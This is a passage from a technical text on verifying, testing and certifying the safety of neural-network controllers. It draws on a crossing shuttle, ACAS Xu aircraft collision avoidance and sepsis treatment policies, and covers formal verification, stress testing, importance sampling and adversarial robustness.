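The 95% holds only if the examples and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about them, as with independent draws from the same source. Even then, it is an average over all images. Suppose the crossing is occupied in 10% of the shuttle's examples, and the set contains the true state for 99% of the clear crossings but only 59% of the occupied ones. The average is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 59%, or 95%. If a retrained policy drives faster and more often arrives before a train has passed, half of the crossings may be occupied. The average then falls to 79%, even though the camera and the network are unchanged.

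Adding a shield changes the mix of states in the same way. Scarbro and colleagues do not claim the safety guarantee they aimed for, because their calibration data describe an unshielded system that acts at random. They suggest collecting new data with the shield running and recalibrating, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

Clopper–Pearson intervals avoid this problem because engineers estimate them separately for each true state. If the sensor misreads 5% of occupied crossings, that rate stays the same under a policy that reaches occupied crossings more often.

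Other road users may also react to the policy. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates and Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who crosses in front of a slow car but might not if the car accelerates. Data from the slow car then give the wrong safety distance for the fast one. The paper's method starts with a distance known to be safe, collects new data after every policy update, and adds a margin for the next update. The margin grows with the size of the change in the car's control inputs and with a limit on how strongly the pedestrian can react. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) uses a similar margin. This approach works best when engineers can change a policy in small steps. A switch from "wait" to "go" can't be made in small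 steps, so the margin for a shuttle could be very large.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits the policy instead. It starts from a policy known to be safe and restricts how much more likely a new policy may make any outcome. This controls risk only on average. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) aims for a high probability that each given policy is safe, but its guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only approximately with limited data.

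A change in the sensor itself is harder to deal with, because fog or a dirty lens alters the error rate within each state. The intervals cover this only if the new error rate stays within them. They also do not cover repeated errors, such as those from the shuttle's stored image. The interval shield would treat the copy as new evidence, and no check that receives only the same two readings could distinguish the copy from a new image.

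## Verifying the trained network before release

A shield checks each action while the controller runs. Before release, engineers can also check a whole region of inputs at once to see whether the policy's network gives the forbidden action the highest score for any of them. For the shuttle, the region could contain every input that represents a train within 200 metres, and the forbidden action would be "go".

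A simulator can test only some of the inputs for which an action is forbidden. A verifier looks for a proof that the network never picks that action for any of them, or for a counterexample, meaning an input for which it does. A proof applies to one set of weights, so engineers have to repeat the verification after every update. It also covers only a single decision. Proving that no sequence of decisions ends in a hazard requires a model of how the system moves, and usually much more computation.

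### Proving that an action never scores highest

Consider an invented network with one input x, which can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7:

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

score of "stop" = 1 + h

score of "go" = 0.5 + 2h

The function max(0, ·) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Bound propagation computes the range of possible values at each layer of the network in turn. Here h lies between 0 and 0.4, so "stop" scores between 1 and 1.4 and "go" between 0.5 and 1.3. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove that "stop" always scores higher. But both scores depend on h, and "go" only reaches 1.3 when h is 0.4, where "stop" scores 1.4. Subtracting the "go" score from the "stop" score before computing the range accounts for this. The difference is 0.5 − h, which is at least 0.1, so "stop" scores higher for every x in the region.

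In larger networks, verifiers carry linear formulas from layer to layer so that shared terms can cancel. A ReLU bends at zero, so if its input could be positive or negative, the verifier encloses it between straight lines. The gap between the lines adds error, which can build up over many layers.

Splitting the region also tightens the bounds. If the verifier cuts the interval at 0.55, 0.625 and 0.6625, even the separate ranges are enough, because the lowest possible score for "stop" is above the highest possible score for "go" in each of the four pieces. The gap is smallest in the last piece, where the lowest "stop" score is 1.325 and the highest "go" score is 1.3. The number of pieces can grow quickly, since splitting each of five inputs into four makes 1,024 pieces.

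An exact solver searches for a counterexample instead. It treats the network as a set of equations, adds the condition that "go" scores at least as high as "stop", and considers both cases of each ReLU. If x is at most 0.5, h is zero and "go" scores 0.5 less than "stop". If x is above 0.5, "go" scores at least as high as "stop" only when x is at least 0.75, which is outside the region. Neither case has a solution, so the property holds. If the region had extended to 0.8, the solver could have returned the counterexample x = 0.8, where "go" scores 1.7 and "stop" scores 1.6.

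With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Their solver, also called Reluplex, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, and avoids most of the combinations in practice. It starts with values that may violate some of the ReLU equations, fixes the violations one at a time, and splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it has to.

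### Collision avoidance for aircraft

Reluplex's main test was ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can give five horizontal advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and solved it in advance, which produced a table with a score for each advisory in each state.

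The table was too large for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that it took up hundreds of gigabytes, and still more than 2 GB after they removed most of the states. They trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in about a thousandth of that reduced space. The best two advisories often have similar scores, so small errors could change which one ranked first. When the table advised a turn, a network trained to minimise squared error gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. This rose to 90–94% when the training put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the ranking.

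These networks learned from a table rather than by trial and error, but they choose actions as a deep Q-network does, by comparing one score per action. The early prototype that researchers usually verify has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 ReLUs in six layers. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that the lowest score marks the best advisory, so a verifier has to reverse the comparison.

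Reluplex proved several properties of the prototype. For example, the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, and never advise it when the intruder is close and on a collision course. It also proved that, for certain inputs, small disturbances do not change the advisory, even if an attacker chooses them. All these results concern single decisions, so they do not rule out a collision caused by a network that advises a correct turn every second but changes direction too often.

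Even for single decisions, the exact wording of the property matters when the state is uncertain. According to Julian and colleagues, ACAS Xu handles sensor errors by taking several possible states, weighting each one's scores by its probability, and picking the action with the best total. Suppose two states are equally likely, and left, straight and right score 10, 9 and 0 in one and 0, 9 and 10 in the other. Straight is not the best action in either state, but it has the best average, 9 compared with 5 for each of the others. So even if a proof shows that an action never scores highest in any single state, a controller that averages over states might still choose it. A stronger proof, that one particular safe action outscores the forbidden one in every state, rules this out because the safe action must then also have the higher average. The proof for the invented network has this stronger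 form.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties like Reluplex's sanity checks, and add the aircraft's motion to the analysis:

1. Divide the possible states into small cells. Use a verifier to list every advisory that the network could give somewhere in each cell.
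2. Start with all the cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each of these cells and each listed advisory, find every cell the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Repeat step 3 until a near-collision becomes reachable or the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the set of reachable states stops changing and contains no near-collision, the system is safe at all later times. A near-collision here is a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and less than 100 feet vertically.

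The verification method was tested on two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X. Verifying the one that advises climbing or descending required 653,600 cells and 52.5 million verifier queries, which took 5.5 processor-hours. The system was proved safe against an intruder in level flight if the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 ft/s² of the expected value. With a pilot delay of up to three seconds, near-collisions became reachable because the network kept reversing its advice while the pilot was still following an earlier advisory. Adding a rule against a second reversal made the system provably safe again. Like a minimum dwell time, this rule limits a sequence of actions, so checking decisions one at a time would not have shown the need for it.

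The system that advises turns was also proved safe under ideal conditions, but the proof failed when position errors could reach 5%. Such a failure is inconclusive because the method assumes that any advisory listed for a cell could occur anywhere in it, so its analysis may include paths that the real aircraft would never take.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found real counterexamples in the 45-network prototype. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards:

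1. Divide all near-collision states into small sets.
2. For each set, compute where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round these earlier states to a grid, run the networks on the grid points, and keep the points where the networks give the advisory that leads to the set.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is where encounters begin.
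5. Replay any complete path on the original networks, without rounding.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder approached from behind while the slower aircraft was already moving out of its path, and the networks turned the slower aircraft back into that path. A system can reduce the average number of collisions in simulation and still cause some that would not otherwise have happened.

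Random simulation found some of these failures. In encounters at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference was shrinking, the average was 0.07, so most batches of 1.5 million produced none. In every failure from 150 million such runs, the network-controlled aircraft was flying at 343 ft/s or less, but the backward search found a failure at 964 ft/s.

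Bak and Tran also proved the system safe when the aircraft it controls flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof took 32 minutes and covers a version that rounds its inputs to the grid. Engineers who rely on the proof have to deploy the rounding step too and keep the aircraft within that speed range.

### Checking every decision against a safe envelope

Sometimes a check of single decisions is enough to prove that every sequence is safe. The shuttle approaching the crossing shows how. It brakes at 2 m/s² and decides once a second. At speed v and distance d from the rails, it can still stop if d is at least v²/4, and it may continue for another second if d is at least v²/4 + v. At 10 m/s, these limits are the 25 m and 35 m calculated earlier. So engineers only need to check the states in between:

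v²/4 ≤ d < v²/4 + v

If "brake" outscores "continue" in all of them, a shuttle that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, however long it runs.

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. The method starts from a control envelope, which is a set of rules for which actions are allowed in each state, and a proof that any controller following these rules stays safe. It then verifies that the network always follows the rules. The main difficulty is that the rules often contain curved boundaries, like v²/4, while standard verifiers accept only linear conditions. The software therefore encloses each curve with straight pieces, passes the resulting linear problems to a standard verifier, and checks any apparent counterexample against the exact formula.

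One study checked eight neural networks for vertical collision avoidance, each used after a different previous advisory. When the intruder flew level, the two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one counterexample, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. When the intruder could also climb or descend, even the two safe networks had counterexamples.

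This is consistent with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for level-flying intruders, which covered smaller networks and followed encounters forward from the start. Teuber and colleagues check every recoverable state, so a counterexample is a bad decision that the network would make in a state that an ordinary encounter may never reach. This stricter test is better for a safety-critical controller, because a gust or a late response can put the system in a state that the forward analysis did not cover. Teuber and colleagues' check leaves out "clear of conflict", so even the two proofs do not cover every advisory.

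### Storing the network's mistakes

If a complete table of correct actions exists, engineers can correct the network's mistakes instead of proving that it makes none. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They compared the networks with the original table at every grid point and stored each point where the two disagreed in a small lookup table. In operation, the controller rounds its input to the nearest grid point, checks the lookup table, and uses the network only if the point is not there. They published results for versions of the two open-source systems in August 2026.

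| System | Grid points | Correct without the lookup table | Size of networks | Size of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 2.2 million | 99.65% | 3.2 MiB | 1.5 MiB |
| Climbs and descents | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.4 MiB | 221 MiB |

Combining the network with a lookup table gives exact agreement without the difficult mathematics of network verification, and the method works for any type of network. A worse network only makes the table larger. Both combined systems fit within the 512 MB of a current flight computer, and a decision took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a workstation.

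The agreement is exact only at the grid points. Between them, the controller's action depends on the rounding. The system for turns has 41 values for the intruder's bearing, an average of 9 degrees apart, which is almost 8,000 feet at a distance of 50,000 feet. A different team published an earlier version of the idea in 2021 that used a verifier to check whole boxes of continuous states, so its guarantee also covered the space between grid points.

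Checking agreement with the table also tests only one decision at a time. If following the table leads to a collision, the corrected network will make the same mistake. Teuber and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found the original ACAS X proposal unsafe, so this is a real possibility. A Safety Net already rounds its inputs, so engineers could in principle apply Bak and Tran's backward search to the network and its corrections together.

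The figures are for simplified systems. The system for turns fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 ft/s. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification would need about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for each of their 40 networks for turns. The method therefore suits problems with a few physical inputs. There are far too many possible camera images to list, and usually nobody has a table of the correct action for each one.

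### Bounding the probability of a collision

Proofs that rule out every collision fail as soon as some unlikely sequence of events leads to one. Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, compute an upper limit on the probability instead. They divide the states into cells and use a verifier to find the set A(c) of actions that the network might take in cell c. The limit for each cell is then

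P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ_i p_i × (highest P among the cells that outcome i can reach)

where p_i is the probability of outcome i after action a. P is 1 for cells that contain a near-collision. This resembles the calculation for a probabilistic shield, but a shield looks for the safest available action. Here the calculation has to assume the most dangerous action that the network might take.

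The limit is useless if the cells are too large: in a simplified test, the first division into 340,000 cells gave a limit of 100%. Splitting the cells where neighbouring risks differed most lowered it to about 3%, with 8.9 million cells. For the full vertical system, the calculation took about 10 days on nine processor cores and gave a guaranteed near-collision probability below 6.05%, starting 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

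A guaranteed risk limit of 6% would not justify releasing a controller. However, this limit is for the worst starting state and is calculated with pessimistic assumptions about the pilot, who responds late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. In the cases compared, the networks' limits were close to the estimated risk of the original table under the same model, so compressing the table into networks seems to have added little risk. This comparison is more informative than the 6% figure, but it does not show that either version is safe enough.

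### Which methods scale

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) compares current verification tools on networks with discrete actions. Many perform similarly on ACAS Xu. On other tasks, such as balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, bound propagation scales better than exact solvers as the number of properties grows. The best tools combine tight linear bounds with efficient splitting. All of these results are for single decisions.

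Finding every unsafe input is harder than deciding whether one exists. For a vertical collision-avoidance network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find the whole unsafe region. An approximate method found 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds, and a sampling method found 90.5% in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%. Engineers can use the fast methods to find where to retrain the network or where a shield is most needed. However, these methods miss almost a tenth of the unsafe region, so engineers cannot use them to establish that the remaining inputs are safe.

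There are no standard benchmarks for verifying whole trajectories, and according to the survey, the main obstacle is the amount of computation required. That amount depends heavily on the region the proof must cover. According to Teuber and colleagues, verifiers can sometimes handle networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, but only for tiny regions around particular inputs. The largest network they checked over its full input range had 270 ReLUs. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are even harder to verify because their attention layers, unlike ReLU layers, are not piecewise linear.

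Engineers who plan to verify a controller should choose a small network with a few physical inputs, such as distance and speed. A separate perception system can turn camera images into those inputs. The proof then covers the controller's decisions but not the perception system, whose errors need their own analysis.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy can respond differently to the same observation because its choice also depends on its hidden state. A verifier that checked every value the hidden state can hold would report failures that no real sequence of observations can produce, because most of those values never occur. Listing only the hidden states that can occur takes too much computation for all but very small networks.

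Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, estimate how common unsafe choices are among realistic hidden states. During training, they record which hidden states occur in each state of the environment, and train a classifier to recognise them. To check a decision, they sample hidden states at random, keep those that the classifier accepts, and count how often the policy picks the unsafe action. The number of accepted samples they need is

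N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the error margin for the sampling and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. A margin of 2 percentage points with δ = 0.0005 takes about 10,400 samples. The classifier's own error adds to the margin.

The method, published in May 2026, was tested on robots that must avoid obstacles on a grid. The table shows the share of hidden states that led to an unsafe choice.

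| Grid | Size of hidden state | Exhaustive method | Realistic states only | All sampled states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 numbers | 1.44% in 223 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 23.9% |
| 8 × 8 | 8 numbers | 13.0% in 1,051 s | 13.4% in 0.02 s | 21.2% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 numbers | no result after 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 4.9% |

The last column shows that unrealistic hidden states can be very misleading, raising the apparent failure rate 17-fold on the smallest grid. The 13% on the 8 × 8 grid comes from policies that had performed well in training, and their average reward did not reveal the problem.

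The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it concerns the share of hidden states, so a history that is common in operation counts no more than a rare one. The classifier can also recognise only histories like those it saw in training. On the largest grid, it was wrong in 1.6% of validation cases and accepted only 13% of the samples. If its error rate is the same on the samples, up to one in eight accepted states could be unrealistic, and the stated margin of 2.6 percentage points would be too narrow.

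The method is useful for finding bad policies, but it cannot measure rare failures precisely enough to show that a policy meets a strict risk limit. Measuring a failure rate to within one in a million at 99% confidence would take about 2.6 trillion accepted samples. Even the most accurate classifier in these tests had an error of about 0.01%, a hundred times that margin.

A controller with an explicit belief filter is much easier to verify. At the crossing, the shuttle's entire memory is one number, the probability that the crossing is occupied. If its policy is an ordinary network that takes this number as input, a verifier can check that "wait" scores higher than "go" for every value from 0.1% to 100%. The policy network then has only one input, like the invented network above. The proof does not cover errors in the probability itself, such as the error a repeated camera image causes.

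## Testing for rare failures and deciding whether to release

Tests run the whole system, including the sensor and the shield, so they can reveal faults that a proof about the policy's network would not, such as a repeated camera image. But a controller fit for release should rarely fail, so most tests will end without a failure.

### What failure-free tests show

Suppose the shuttle completes n independent test crossings without a collision. If its true collision rate is p per crossing, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the same rule in drug safety, where it gives an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that never occurred in a trial.

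After 3,000 crossings without a collision, the shuttle's collision rate could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. To show at the same confidence that the shuttle meets its limit of one collision per million crossings, engineers need 3 million crossings without a collision, or about 4.7 million if one collision occurs. The same calculation applies to subgroups. If a train was on the crossing in only 300 of the 3,000 tests, the collision rate when a train is there could still be 1%.

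Evidence from before the tests can reduce these numbers. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses conservative Bayesian inference. Assessors state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method assumes the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs. Suppose the shuttle's engineers are 90% confident before testing that its collision rate is at most one in ten million. By the paper's formula, they then need about 830,000 crossings without a collision to be 95% confident that the rate is at most one in a million. If they start out only 50% confident, they need 3.3 million. The reduction depends on the engineers' prior confidence, which they must support with evidence.

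Salako and Muhammad apply the method to a monitor that either allows a driving decision or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. In one example, it fails once after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions. It must then make about 10¹³ more correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence in it. An analysis that ignores the type of failure gives a number about a thousand times too low. Testers should therefore record the type of each failure as well as how often failures occur.

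The assumption that runs are independent matters even more. When Salako and Muhammad allow some doubt about it, confidence first rises as failure-free runs accumulate, then falls towards zero. A very long series of successes can mean that conditions stayed easy, even if the system fails often in other conditions. A million crossings on one quiet line in good weather are therefore much weaker evidence than the 3/n rule implies.

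### Searching for likely failures

Plain simulation, which draws conditions at their natural frequencies, also needs many runs to measure a small failure rate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of about 10^−r with a 10% error takes about 10^(r+2) runs. For a probability of one in a million, that is 100 million runs.

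Adaptive stress testing looks for failures directly. A second reinforcement-learning agent controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as sensor noise, and learns to make the controller fail. The version in Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, uses these rewards:

- At each step, the agent receives log p(x), where p(x) is the probability density of the disturbance x that it chose.
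- If the run ends in a collision, it receives no further penalty.
- If the run ends without one, it receives −α − c × d, where d is the smallest distance to the other vehicle and α and c are constants.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the agent gets the most reward by finding the most likely sequence of disturbances that causes a collision. Suppose the shuttle's simulator repeats the previous image 10% of the time, and the crossing is occupied. The chance of two separate false "clear" readings is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.00225, and its logarithm is −6.1. The chance of one false reading followed by a repeated image is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005, with a logarithm of −5.3, so a successful search finds the sequence with the repeated image. It can do so only if the simulator includes that fault.

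*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports a search of this kind on a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the simulator was too complicated to control each disturbance directly, so the agent chose the seeds for the simulator's random number generators. The search found several types of near-collision, which the researchers reported to the developers. The researchers also searched for encounters in which ACAS X did worse than the system it was meant to replace. The results became part of the certification case for ACAS X.

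Warner and colleagues tested a commercial planner for driverless trucks in a scenario where a car cuts in front, with noise in the truck's estimate of the car's position. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs, which puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate. A stress-testing agent trained for 1,000 runs then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further runs. It also caused a collision in every run when the cut-in distance was 5 metres longer or shorter.

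The 94.6% measures how good the agent is at causing collisions and can't be used to estimate how often the truck would crash in service. The agent also kept finding variations of one pattern. Another method repeatedly trained a generative model on the most dangerous 30% of noise sequences. It caused collisions in only 3.1% of 300 runs, but these were more varied and much more likely to occur naturally. Four of its nine collisions were unavoidable because the truck physically couldn't brake hard enough. The other five were failures of the planner, which teach developers more than hundreds of versions of the same unlikely crash.

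### Estimating a small rate with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the tests and then corrects for this. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give each run θ the weight

w(θ) = (probability of θ in service) / (probability of θ in the test)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. On average it equals the true rate if every failure that can happen in service can also happen in the test.

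Suppose the shuttle takes two independent readings and goes only if both are "clear". In service, the crossing is occupied 10% of the time and a reading misses a train 5% of the time. The testers raise both figures to 50%. A collision requires an occupied crossing and two false readings, so each collision has the weight

w = (0.1 / 0.5) × (0.05 / 0.5) × (0.05 / 0.5) = 0.002

Of 1,000 test runs, about 125 end in a collision. Weighting each collision by 0.002 gives an estimated rate of 125 × 0.002 / 1,000, or 0.025% per approach, which matches the exact value of 0.1 × 0.05². The typical error is about 8% of the estimate, and plain simulation would need about 570,000 runs for the same precision. But the weights are only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate them. If the camera repeats its previous image 10% of the time and the testers do not know this, the true rate is 0.073%, almost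 three times the estimate.

For road vehicles, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) chooses which events to make more common in tests by multiplying how often other drivers make a given manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it leads to a crash. That estimate is based on how human drivers would respond, so if a driverless car has trouble with a manoeuvre that humans handle easily, the tests will include too few examples of it.

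If the test makes a real failure too rare, a single run can get an enormous weight. To prevent this, Dietrich and colleagues draw a share α of the runs from the dangerous conditions and the rest from normal ones, which keeps every weight below W = 1/(1 − α). They then prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, Z is the estimated rate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results, counting runs without a failure as zero.

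In a test on a simulated quadrotor drone, a million runs with importance sampling gave an upper limit of 1.38% on the failure rate, compared with 1.43% from a million plain runs. The true rate was about 1.37%. This gain would disappear for a very safe controller because, at 95% confidence, the last term of the importance-sampling bound alone is more than 8.6/N, while N plain runs without a failure give a limit of 3/N. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure a known type of failure, but this bound cannot reduce the 3 million crossings that the shuttle needs.

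### Evaluating a treatment policy from past records

In medicine, trying an untested policy on patients could harm them, and there is often no accurate simulator, so researchers estimate from past records how patients would have fared under the policy. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common test case. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) divide each treatment into five dose levels, which gives 25 possible actions. The policy chooses one every four hours.

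The basic estimate uses the same reweighting, with the doctors' choices as the test conditions:

V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ_i w_i G_i, where w_i = Π_t π(a_t | h_t) / μ(a_t | h_t)

Here G_i is the outcome for patient i, h_t is the patient's record up to decision t, π is the new policy, and μ is the estimated probability that doctors chose the recorded action a_t. The weight is a product over all decisions, so it varies enormously when there are many of them. Suppose the new policy always recommends one action, and doctors choose that action half the time. Over three days, or 18 decisions, only one record in 262,144 matches the policy throughout, and it gets a weight of 262,144. A database of 20,000 patients probably contains no such record.

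Pei and colleagues reduce this problem by keeping their policy close to what doctors do. A language model trained to imitate doctors proposes several actions, and a separate network picks the one with the best predicted outcome. They evaluate the policy with a doubly robust estimate, which predicts outcomes with a model and uses the weights only to correct the model's errors. For patients not used in training, the estimated gain over doctors was 0.214 on the study's outcome score, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q evaluation, which learns to predict the policy's long-term outcomes from the same records, also estimated a gain.

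The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods miss anything the records omit. Suppose half of the patients look severely ill to an experienced doctor, but the records do not show this. A drug lowers the death rate from 60% to 50% in these patients and from 20% to 15% in the others. If doctors give it to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the others, 43% of treated patients die, compared with 28% of untreated ones, so the drug appears harmful even though it helps both groups. Recording more patients in the same way does not remove the error.

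Researchers can at least calculate how strong such a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study of when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in more than 14,000 patients with septic shock. The study projected that following its policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. The E-value was 1.46, so a hidden factor could explain the whole effect if it was associated with both the treatment and the outcome by a risk ratio of 1.46. A doctor's impression of how ill a patient looks could plausibly be associated that strongly with both.

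Grouping data into four-hour intervals can also reverse the apparent order of events. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined records of patients on insulin. When a glucose reading and the resulting dose change fell into the same interval, the change could appear to come first. This happened to more than 70% of such pairs.

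They then trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetes patients and tested them in the simulator. Every policy trained on data grouped into four-hour intervals did worse than the controller that had generated the data. Fitted Q evaluation on the grouped data predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved, but its predictions were reasonably accurate on data with the original timing. Pei and colleagues also use four-hour intervals and fitted Q evaluation, though the size of the error may differ for sepsis because the simulated decisions came at random times.

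Some studies instead check whether patients did better when their doctors' choices happened to match the policy's. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this and states that the results show associations, not causal effects. Doctors may follow standard treatment more often in patients who are easier to treat.

Past records can help researchers reject bad policies and choose which policy to test in a supervised trial, but they are too weak to justify releasing it. Such trials are rare. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied entirely on past records and only three included a trial with patients.

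### Corrupted and hostile observations

The 3/n rule assumes that test conditions resemble those in service, but an attacker can search for an input that makes the controller fail, however rare that input is in normal use. The usual model of such an attack is a state-adversarial MDP, which *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines. In this model, the policy receives an altered state within a set distance of the true one, while the environment responds to the true state and the chosen action.

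Small changes to many inputs can flip a policy's action because their effects add up. Suppose a policy has 75 inputs, and the gap between its two highest action scores changes by 0.05 for each unit of change in any input. Changing one input by 0.2 moves the gap by only 0.01, but changing all 75 by 0.2, each in the direction that favors the second-best action, moves it by 0.75, which may be enough to turn "wait" into "go".

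In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) measured this with four simulated robots on an 8 × 8 grid. Each robot sees the cells around it and can wait or move in four directions. The table shows the share of robots that reached their goals normally and under 21 types and strengths of disturbance, including random sensor noise and deliberate attacks.

| Training | No disturbance | Average over 21 disturbances | Worst disturbance |
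|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| With attacks during training | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| With attacks and an extra stability term | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

The attack training included altered observations and penalised the policy for changing its action probabilities when an observation changed slightly. Ahmed also chose which version of the policy to keep based on its results under attack. These steps recovered most of the lost performance and barely reduced performance in normal operation.

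The true worst case is probably lower than the last column shows. The 2.5% came from a simple one-step attack, while a more elaborate attack of the same size, with ten steps and five attempts, left the standard policy at 72.5%. The more thorough search did less damage, so it missed harmful inputs, and Ahmed does not claim to have found the worst one. The study also deliberately leaves out an easy defence for the grid. Every input is normally 0 or 1, so rounding would remove any change of 0.2. This would not work for a camera image, which has no such fixed values.

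A certificate of action stability avoids the need to search for attacks. One method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the observation many times and takes the action that the policy chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the policy chooses that action with probability p, the action cannot change as long as the total size of the disturbance is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

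where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.98, R is about 0.21.

In Ahmed's tests, the average R for the best policy was 0.141. Changing one of its 75 inputs by 0.2 exceeds this, and changing all of them by 0.2 is a change of size 1.7. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed policy, which reached its goals about 65% of the time even without an attack, so Ahmed recommends using the policy without smoothing. A shuttle that always goes would also have a perfect stability certificate, even when going is the wrong action. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) instead certifies a minimum level of performance for the policy, which is closer to what a release decision requires.

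An attacker may also change what the sensors detect without tampering with the sensors themselves. Ahmed cites 2020 work by Gleave and colleagues, who showed that an opponent with a suitable policy can defeat agents trained by playing against themselves. Every observation in such an attack can be accurate, so a limit on sensor error offers no protection. To test the shuttle, testers could let a stress-testing agent drive the other vehicles and reward it for causing a collision.

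### Release, reject or abstain

Someone finally has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, present a rule for this decision. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of the operating conditions that the engineers have specified. The rule has four steps:

1. Test the candidate in a simulator, mainly in conditions near the boundary between success and failure.
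2. Give a summary of the results to a trained network, which predicts a risk r between 0 and 1.
3. Calculate a margin q by conformal prediction from 500 other policies that have already been labelled safe or unsafe.
4. Release the candidate if r + q is at most 0.05, and reject it if r is above 0.05. Otherwise, abstain and use the backup controller.

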